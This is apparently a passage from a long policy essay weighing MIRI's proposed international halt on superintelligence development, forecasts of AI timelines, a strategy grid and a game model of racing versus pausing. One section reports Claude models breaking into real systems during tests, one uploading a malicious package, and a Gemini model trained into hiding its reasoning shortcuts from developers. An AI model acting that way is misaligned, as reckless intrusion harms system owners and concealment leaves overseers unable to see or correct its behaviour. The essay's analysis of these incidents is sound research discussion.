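### How MIRI's agreement would work

Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, and either could veto any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, subject to those vetoes. Other countries would join without a vote unless the Council made them members. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares's own version, instead has a 15-member council that decides by majority, with seats for the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten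 elected countries. MIRI's arrangement is less fair to smaller countries, but the United States and China are more likely to accept it.

The agreement limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, that a training run uses:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
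- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement bans training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For models that already exist, the agreement bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that training at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars. Developers could still run more powerful models they had trained before the agreement. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody knows what a model can do until after training. It is also unknown how much computation superintelligence requires, so MIRI calls its choice of limit a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the sensible thing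 is to brake.

To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The agreement measures computing power in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen such chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose dealing with the largest clusters first, because those could break the upper limit fastest:

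| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registering all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The draft text, however, gives countries only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit. On this timetable, they would miss the deadline for the smallest clusters.

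Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with the technicians who build datacenters. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China is developing its own supply chain, which would need monitoring too.

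Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. With 2025's methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work. Any chips they could not verify would have to stay off. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (June 2026) proposed equipment that operators could quickly add to existing datacenters. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its team's recent papers describes software that recognizes training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data. These are still research proposals, and Scher and colleagues expected secure controls built into the chips to take two to five years.

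Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, so the agreement also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in former AI labs. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher explores more than 20 ways to check compliance. One is to have software review training code and refer only suspicious cases to a person.

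Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. If one of them worked on superintelligence, coalition members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its facilities. Members would agree not to treat such attacks as aggression. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

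The rules are weakest against the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. A member that suspects a secret project can request a challenge inspection at short notice, but the Council must approve it unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would have to rely on its own spies and, in the end, on the threat of attack. Between these two countries, the agreement therefore depends on much the same threat as MAIM, although it gives them an earlier red line and far more information.

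Work towards superintelligence could resume when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest this might require an alignment field with a years-long record of success, wide agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project. They leave the details to later leaders and warn that the halt could last decades.

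MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They could begin with joint pledges, a secure channel between officials, and advance notice of large training runs, then test verification methods before accepting limits. The hotline for AI incidents that the White House took steps towards in November 2026 would be one of these early measures. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement suggests that a crisis or near miss could then speed up the process.

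### Which premises the halt needs

Yudkowsky and Soares's case assumes that alignment is very hard. The 10% argument still applies without that premise, because it requires only a serious chance of failure. If alignment were no longer a concern, a halt might still appeal to people who feared war or misuse, and Scher and colleagues invite their support.

A government that supported a halt only to avoid war would need to believe that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage, since that is why rivals might attack. It would also need verification and reciprocity, probably more than Yudkowsky and Soares do. If developers could control superintelligence, a country that secretly built it while others stopped would gain a great deal.

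Misuse alone is a weaker reason for a halt. Terrorists don't need a decisive advantage to kill many people, and they might use models that already exist, which the agreement mostly leaves in use. Limits on who can use dangerous models, such as those Washington imposed in June 2026, address the problem more directly. They also depend less on other countries doing the same, because a country that guards its own models is safer even if others don't guard theirs. But if people could download dangerous models elsewhere, governments would still need international controls and a way to check that they were being applied.

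How much verification a halt needs depends on what governments believe. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions. A leader who was sure that superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to build it in secret, so inspectors would mainly need to catch the unconvinced. But leaders can't be sure what other leaders believe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) observes that an agreement may be politically feasible only if states can verify it. The case for a global halt therefore depends on the assumption that states can verify compliance, unless every government able to build superintelligence already fears it, which is unlikely.

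Verification may also get harder during a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause, pay to monitor each other and respond if one cheats. Their cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can more quickly reach the level of AI at which development stopped, leaving the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last through month 18.9, which depends on the example's assumptions but is far short of decades. MIRI's agreement allows the Council to limit annual chip production because growing computing power makes verification harder. If Gan is right, a long halt would probably require such a limit.

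The argument also needs reciprocity. If China ignored an American halt, the world would soon face the same danger from a different developer.

### What China has said about restraint

Amodei says that autocracies would keep going despite a halt. China's official statements leave it unclear whether China would. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. Its AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 listed, among future risks, AI that tries to take control from people. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, China proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI.

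None of this commits China to stopping work on superintelligence. The nuclear agreement required little of China, since it did not have to give up any AI development. When Amodei combined his plan for a slower pace with tighter chip controls, Beijing called the proposal a Cold War script. China might respond differently to MIRI's agreement, which would give it a veto equal to America's and access to supervised chips, but there is no good evidence yet either way.

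China has similar reasons to doubt the United States, whose declared aim is to win the race. Line 8 therefore requires leaders in both countries to change their minds. Both countries have acknowledged some dangers, which makes this easier to imagine but does not show that either would make a large sacrifice.

### Evidence on alignment from 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that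 the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behavior.

Supporters of a halt can point out that a company known for its work on safety did not prevent this, and that an equally reckless but more capable model could do far more damage. Amodei's side can reply that the models had been given a false description of their situation, did roughly what the testers asked, and did not hide it. Both readings are reasonable. The incidents are evidence for line 2 because they show that models can ignore signs that they are causing real harm. The incidents are much weaker evidence for line 3 because the models showed no sign of seeking power for themselves.

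Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a more worrying result from a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, which made the problem harder to see. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests meant to tempt it. That is encouraging, but less reassuring when training can teach a model to leave out what its developers dislike. The accidental training result also supports the claim by Scher and colleagues that developers cannot simply set a model's goals. It remains open whether researchers could learn to do so without a halt.

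### Secret projects and smaller clusters

An obvious objection to any halt is that someone will cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A secret project with 10,000 of them would reach the agreement's upper limit in just over a day and 100 times that limit in about four months. The chips alone would draw seven megawatts, and intelligence agencies can probably find a datacenter of that size. They might not find one with 1,000 chips, and finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

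A cheat could therefore spread the chips over many small sites. MIRI describes a simulation by its researcher Robi Rahman in which developers with less than $4 billion of hardware could pass 10²⁶ FLOP by training a large model across clusters too small for regulators to notice. A determined government could afford that. Rahman recommends chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and limits on unregistered hardware. MIRI's agreement includes versions of all three, and a working tracking system would make it hard to hide the purchase of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The greater danger probably comes from chips that governments or smugglers hide before tracking begins.

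Algorithmic progress makes every hidden chip more useful. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability, but this may be an underestimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines newer models and finds a yearly fall of 16- to 60-fold. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version considered this too high as a measure of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests a several-fold yearly fall, possibly tenfold or more, but calls existing estimates very uncertain.

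The difference matters because the agreement's upper limit is 100 times the level at which monitoring begins. If computation needs fall by a factor of k each year, an ability that now requires a training run at the upper limit will need no monitored run at all after

log 100 / log k years.

That is 4.2 years at threefold progress, two years at tenfold and just over 13 months at 60-fold. Scher and colleagues answer that the research ban would slow this progress and that the Technical Body could lower the limits. But the ban would need to slow progress greatly, since even the threefold rate would make the original limits ineffective long before a halt of decades ended. Lower limits would cover more people's computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that earlier work on such agreements had not assessed at what point enforcement fails as violations come to need less computation.

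MIRI's draft agreement focuses on preventing new training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence research. In 2026, AI is helping to build its successors, so governments that adopted the agreement would also have to monitor what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues expected such monitoring to be more invasive than preventing training, and warned that it might become impossible as models improved.

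Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may be unable to tell when restraint is no longer possible. Barnett recommends taking early steps that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips and developing ways to verify how they are used. These steps would keep a halt possible without committing anyone to it, so even a government that rejects line 3 could reasonably take them.

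### How a halt would end

Some critics say that MIRI has no exit plan. Its conditions for resuming include no measurable test, and because the Council works by consensus, either the United States or China could indefinitely block any increase in the limits. A country might do so because it still feared extinction, or because it expected its rival to win once the race resumed. Scher and colleagues could reply that leaders will know more about alignment in ten or twenty years than anyone can write into an agreement today. That is a good reason to leave the technical standard open, but it doesn't explain how the two countries would settle a dispute over whether the standard had been met.

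The halt could also slow the alignment research that is meant to end it. Researchers would mostly have to study models from before the halt, although the Technical Body could permit some larger experiments. Aschenbrenner proposes handing alignment research over to more capable AI, but the halt would rule this out. Scher and colleagues object to his proposal that early AGI might not be able to solve the hardest alignment problems, and that building anything more capable would bring back the danger. They also doubt that anyone could be sure an AI given this work was trying to help.

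If alignment is as hard as proponents of a halt think, a halt is well worth the lost experiments. But if alignment is only moderately hard, a halt might prevent researchers from finding that out, because they need something useful to study as well as time. Either way, line 5 needs more argument than it gets.

### What people would give up

A halt would leave today's AI in use and allow new AI for specific purposes, but people would have to wait for anything that only superintelligence could provide. Suppose, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would end all death and that a halt would eliminate the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 800 million deaths, or about 13 years of deaths at the current rate. Anyone who counted only the lives of people alive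 today might then reject a halt longer than that. If the chance of extinction were 95%, the same reasoning would justify waiting for more than 120 years.

A long halt is easier to justify with less optimistic assumptions about superintelligence, or for someone who cares about future generations, since extinction would prevent them from existing. But the calculation shows that a 10% risk of extinction doesn't automatically justify a halt of decades, even for someone who takes extinction very seriously.

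The agreement would also give its enforcers a great deal of power. They would monitor datacenters, follow researchers' careers and decide which research was legal. The United States and China would dominate the Council, and either might use a claim about superintelligence as a pretext for attacking an enemy. MIRI's draft forbids using such attacks to seize territory or change a government, and requires the attacker to explain itself publicly. But the Council judges whether an attack was justified, so an American or Chinese veto could prevent any penalty.

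Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence. This is a good reply to someone who expects alignment to succeed, but Yudkowsky and Soares cannot rely on it in the same way because they expect that nobody would control the AI. They would have to argue instead that a powerful enforcement body is dangerous but that people could survive it and perhaps reform it later.

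### Two other calls for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit led by Max Tegmark, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The statement sets no limits on computation and has no plan for inspections or enforcement, so people can sign it without agreeing to restrict chips, research or ordinary frontier models. MIRI would stop development much earlier, before AI could automate AI research, and its conditions for resuming include scientific consensus but not public support. Support for the statement is therefore not evidence of equal support for MIRI's terms.

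The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is closer to MIRI's proposal. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. MIRI avoids defining its limits by a model's traits because developers may discover those traits only after training. The bill is also American legislation, while MIRI's agreement would bind China too. Unless other countries followed, a pause under the bill would probably gain little more than the six months that Scher and colleagues expect if the United States stopped alone.

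Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the kind of research MIRI most wants to stop, but regulators would have to decide how much help human researchers could get from AI.

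## What longer or shorter timelines do to each position

Many forecasters expect superintelligence to take much longer than the four strategies assume. No government can know in advance who is right, so a government that chooses a strategy that works on only one timeline risks having it fail.

### Forecasts and their milestones

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave one of the shortest current timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI that a company would rather have working alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

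Their main new evidence was a report by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, and was about to sell shares to the public.

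Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also from 2026, is more cautious. It puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about double the previous estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) about AGI. It defined AGI as AI on the market that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half the panel also had to agree that it existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it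 arrived, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. Lifland and colleagues see at least a 35% chance that a milestone harder in most ways will be reached more than a decade earlier. So the two groups do disagree, although some of the experts may have expected governments to slow AI down.

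The panel's record on short-term progress is a reason to doubt its forecasts. Its median expert expected AI to complete software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

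But a forecaster who is wrong about benchmarks can still be right about AGI. Ege Erdil expects AGI to take decades. According to Epoch AI, he differs from Lifland largely because he thinks benchmarks reveal less about progress towards AGI. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives a reason to take that view seriously. The best-known measurements cover clearly specified programming tasks whose results a computer can check, but the messier parts of AI research could take many more years to automate.

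### What each strategy needs time for

Now suppose that only the timeline changes, and that it gives the years until superintelligence if nobody deliberately slows down.

With less than two years left, the United States could not carry out The Project as Aschenbrenner designed it. Congress would have to fund it, the labs would have to merge, and engineers would have to finish a secure site before it held anything worth stealing. The government could take over existing companies instead, but it would then be relying on their existing security. In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland and Halstead, judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against AI agents. In November Lifland and colleagues added that if a company trained a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model, so the winner's lead might last only until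 the files were copied.

A national project suits a timeline of five to ten years much better than one of more than twenty. On the longer timeline, today's seven-month lead would be little help in predicting who would finish first, and a crash program would alarm China long before there was anything to win. Kannegieter also warns that emergency measures, such as nationalizing labs or keeping out foreign researchers, could stifle the research that makes AI safe. A government with decades to spare has little reason to take that risk.

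Chip controls take time to work. If superintelligence is less than two years away, many of the chips that matter are already in datacenters or on order, so the coalition would have roughly the lead it has today and little time to recruit members. Controls would probably matter most over the next three to ten years, while training needs new generations of chips that China can't yet make in quantity. Over twenty years China would probably build its own supply chain, and an embargo would give it another reason to do so.

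Suppose the coalition nevertheless kept a tenfold advantage in chips the whole time. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a rival with a tenth of the chips and no way to get more would reach the same ability after

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

The coalition would have to enforce its embargo for two decades to gain those two years at the end. It would probably need them less by then, because alignment researchers would already have had twenty years to work on the problem.

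Rivals can begin sabotage at once, but stable deterrence takes longer. To keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals agree on an escalation ladder, move datacenters away from cities and arrange inspections. Rivals would have trouble doing any of this in under two years, but five to ten years might be enough.

Whether rivals could still detect a project in twenty years depends on why superintelligence took so long. If it needs vastly more computation than today's models, the first project to build it will be enormous and hard to hide. If the obstacle is a missing idea, a team that finds it might need only ordinary equipment, and spies who count chips could miss the project. So a long timeline doesn't necessarily weaken MAIM, even though computation is getting cheaper.

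Unlike the other strategies, a halt would change the timeline itself. With less than two years left, states probably could not register every small chip cluster or build secure controls into chips, but they could shut down the largest datacenters first and use the time gained to do the rest. Lifland and colleagues favor this kind of approach, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A short timeline rules out a gradual sequence of pledges and trial inspections and leaves leaders little time to become convinced of the danger.

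If superintelligence were five to twenty years away, governments could test verification before they had to rely on it. If it were more than twenty years away, an immediate halt would deprive people of useful AI for little extra safety. Cheap early steps, such as keeping track of AI chips, would still be worthwhile.

### How takeoff speed changes the answer

The arrival date determines how long governments have to prepare for AGI, and takeoff speed determines how long they have to react once it exists. If AGI arrived in 2028 and took ten years to become superintelligence, a seven-month lead would be a small fraction of that time, and governments could still negotiate after AGI existed. If it arrived in 2045 and took one year, they would have almost two decades to prepare, but a seven-month lead could decide the outcome, and an inspection system that wasn't ready when AGI arrived would come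 too late.

A fast takeoff makes a national project more tempting and more dangerous. Under MAIM, rivals would have less time to notice an intelligence recursion and work through the steps of escalation. Supporters of a halt would have more reason to stop development before takeoff, because they would be less likely to stop it afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how fast takeoff would be. METR (2025) describes some who expect automated AI research to transform the economy and others who doubt such dramatic effects. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts takeoff separately from arrival, lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff in summer 2026, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from many software improvements. Halstead adjusted further for unknown delays. In a quarter of his simulations, AI takes at least six months to get from automating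 programming to matching top experts at virtually everything. Chip production could also limit takeoff. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year.

### A grid of timelines and alignment difficulty

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (December 2024), by Martin, Bullock and Katzke, varies the timeline and the difficulty of alignment together. It compares three strategies:

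- **Cooperative development:** governments use laws and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead, and those developers spread protective AI before dangerous AI becomes common.
- **Strategic advantage:** the United States or a small alliance takes charge of its AI labs and tries to win the race.
- **Global moratorium:** states jointly stop or greatly slow the most advanced AI.

Aschenbrenner's project is a strategic advantage plan, and MIRI's halt is a moratorium. Amodei's coalition lies between strategic advantage and cooperative development. Martin, Bullock and Katzke list Anthropic among the supporters of cooperative development, but a coalition that uses chip controls to gain military superiority also resembles strategic advantage. They do not include MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues had not yet published it.

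In the grid, a timeline is the number of years until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Timelines range from about three years to more than thirty, with under five counted as short and over twenty as long. Alignment difficulty ranges from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, alignment requires methods that are still experimental, such as tools for examining a model's inner workings. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

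Cooperative development does best when alignment is easier and timelines are longer. If the timeline is long enough, the authors prefer it at any level of difficulty, because researchers might find a safer kind of AI while countries learned to cooperate. They favor strategic advantage when timelines are short and alignment is easy or moderately hard. At difficulty levels 5 and 6, they also favor it on longer timelines, because they doubt that ordinary regulation would make competing companies careful enough. They favor a moratorium when alignment is very hard, unless the timeline is long. They also favor one if AI is extremely close (around 2027 in their grid), even when alignment is easier, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse, instability or war.

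The grid reflects the authors' judgment rather than data or a formal model. It also assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts with no preference among them. Both assumptions matter most in the extremely short column, where a moratorium wins partly because the grid leaves out how hard it would be to arrange one in time. The authors consider a moratorium the hardest of the three to get governments to adopt.

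According to the paper, a longer timeline would probably bring a slower takeoff, since AI would have more years to improve from its present level. That is plausible, but there could be exceptions. If progress stalled for twenty years for lack of one idea, companies might by then have enough chips to exploit it very quickly. The paper says something similar would probably happen if a moratorium stopped AI research while chips continued to improve.

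### Choosing under uncertainty

A government that knew its exact place on the grid could read off which strategy to choose. Suppose instead that it sees a 60% chance of a short timeline and, independently, a 25% chance that alignment is very hard. The scores below are invented, with 100 as the best possible outcome, but the highest-scoring strategy in each row is the one the grid would suggest.

| Timeline and alignment | Probability | Strategic advantage | Moratorium | Cooperative development |
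|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, manageable | 45% | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Short, very hard | 15% | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Long, manageable | 30% | 50 | 55 | 80 |
| Long, very hard | 10% | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| **Weighted average** | | **52** | **58** | **48.5** |

The government would race if it planned only for the most likely row, but if it considered all four, it would choose a moratorium because the outcome is never very bad. It would do so even though a moratorium is the best choice in only one row, which has a probability of 15%.

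A reader made much the same objection to the grid, arguing that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favors a moratorium. One of the grid's authors replied that it shows the best strategy for someone certain of both the timeline and the difficulty, and agreed that including uncertainty would probably favor a moratorium more. But the author warned that a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible, because careful developers would lose the chance to build defenses against reckless ones.

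The example can include that possibility. Suppose a moratorium that some countries secretly break scores 30, 0, 40 and 10 in the four rows, for an average of 26.5. If f is the chance that the moratorium holds, it beats racing only when

58f + 26.5(1 − f) > 52, or f > 81%.

Uncertainty about alignment favors a moratorium, but uncertainty about enforcement can reverse that result. The required chance depends on the scores.

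Governments can also change strategy. Martin, Bullock and Katzke think cooperative development can turn into either of the other strategies, whereas a country that has started an arms race will find it hard to win back its rivals' trust. This is a good reason to begin with cooperation when timelines are long, but a much weaker one when they are under two years, because a government may not get a chance to switch.

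### Slower change and stronger defenses

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the premise that superintelligence is imminent. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. In slides on the essay, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades, and advises governments to promote the technology's spread and improve resilience. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes resilience as the ability to adapt quickly to unforeseen effects, without relying on forecasts or trying to prevent every harm.

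In a 2026 note, Narayanan argues that automating tasks need not cause an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan expects people to remain essential in research too, doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. Science as a whole might even slow down while individual researchers produce more, since those using similar AI models may end up with similar ideas.

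METR's estimate is evidence against the more skeptical part of this argument, because it suggests that AI has sped up a whole company's progress as well as its programmers' output. That speedup still falls short of an intelligence recursion. If Narayanan is right that people will stay essential, no country is likely to gain a decisive advantage within months, which is the emergency that the Project, the chip embargo and the threat of sabotage are meant to address.

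The argument is less reassuring about attacks, because a hacker can immediately use a new technology against a hospital that may take years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience partly answers this, if institutions become resilient quickly enough. Narayanan also thinks AI that improves itself without human involvement could upset the balance of control, and considers it a better target for regulation than computing power. Someone who doubts short timelines could therefore support limiting the kind of research that MIRI most wants to stop, without supporting MIRI's limits on training.

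Defensive acceleration, a version of cooperative development, means building protective technology faster than the dangers it protects against develop. Vitalik Buterin, one of its advocates, relies mainly on private developers. Carl Shulman emphasizes defenses against biological and cyber attacks, and AI that helps governments make better decisions. Holden Karnofsky wants careful AI developers to supply defensive systems before reckless ones catch up. All three approaches need defenses to be invented some time before the corresponding threats spread. In two years, developers could fix a great deal of software, but they would struggle to prepare every hospital and power grid. In twenty years they could do far more, but defenses against other people's AI would still be little help to a developer that had lost control of the world's most powerful system.

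The hands-off approach that Hendrycks and colleagues reject would leave even defense to the market. Martin, Bullock and Katzke concede that liability rules and voluntary commitments might be enough if takeoff is slow and developers behave responsibly. But companies would also need a commercial reason to protect people who aren't their customers. The Trump administration began close to the hands-off approach but moved away from it in June 2026, while superintelligence was still a forecast.

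## A game model that turns the premises into racing or pausing

Even a government that is sure of its timeline has to guess what its rival will do. Supporters of a race usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Supporters of restraint often see a trust game, in which racing is better only if the rival races. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties because each side would gain by breaking it, while in a trust game each side mainly needs assurance that the other is keeping it.

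Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout implies a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published by Edward Roussel and colleagues in May 2026, presents a model in which either description can be right, depending mostly on how bad loss of control would be.

### The payoffs

Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose once whether to race or pause. Five quantities determine what they get:

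- Δ is the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size. At Δ = 0 the states are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of lost control. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C, and C can be greater than 1.
- σ is uncertainty. When it is small, a slight gap in capability almost settles the race. When it is large, the race is closer to a coin toss.
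- s is safety, the chance that a winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The 15% risk from racing is Roussel and colleagues' reading of expert surveys.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The follower's chance is 1 − P. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost equal to 1 − s, or 0.15, of extra capability. Dividing by the uncertainty gives the boost's effect on the odds, B = (1 − s)/σ.

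A state's expected payoff is then

P(win) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(lose) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C],

where sᵢ is its own safety and sⱼ is its rival's. Only the winner's safety matters, because the race ends when somebody wins.

### The four thresholds

Suppose first that the rival pauses. Let P now be the chance of winning for the state in question if both pause, and P⁺ its chance if it races alone. Pausing is at least as good as racing when

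P + (1 − P)(1 − W) ≥ P⁺[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P⁺)(1 − W).

Subtracting 1 − W from both sides, dividing by P⁺ and rearranging gives

(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W(1 − P/P⁺).

On the left is the danger added by racing, multiplied by the fall from victory to catastrophe. On the right is the prize, multiplied by the share of the racer's wins that it owes to racing. That share equals (1 − P)(1 − exp(−B)), so the state will join a pause when

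C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.

Now suppose the rival races. Let P⁻ be the chance of winning for a state that pauses alone. The same steps lead to

(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ sW(P/P⁻ − 1),

and the state will pause alone when

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

Each formula gives one threshold for the leader and one for the follower, for four in total. The fifth numbered line of the paper's appendix contains a misprint, but the appendix's final formulas match the ones given here.

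### Two level rivals

Take W = 1, σ = 0.1 and no gap in capability. Each state has a 50% chance if both do the same thing, but one that races alone wins 82% of the time. The threshold for joining a pause is then about 1.6, and the threshold for pausing alone is about 8.9. The payoffs on either side of these thresholds show how the game changes:

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
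|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

An outcome is stable if neither state can do better by changing its own choice. The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). The second row is a trust game. In the third row, catastrophe is so bad that a state would rather pause and probably lose than join a race between two careless developers.

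C is easier to interpret if we compare loss of control with defeat. When W is 1, defeat is one unit worse than victory and loss of control is 1 + C units worse. Racing is therefore the only stable outcome if loss of control is less than about 2.6 times as bad as defeat, and both states pause if it is more than about 9.9 times as bad. Anyone who thinks loss of control is better than defeat, as in "Better dead than Red", has a C below zero and will race.

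Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on how much each state trusts the other to pause. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. At C = 4 it needs to be 31% sure, and at C = 6 only 13%. A government that became more worried about loss of control would therefore need less evidence that its rival would pause.

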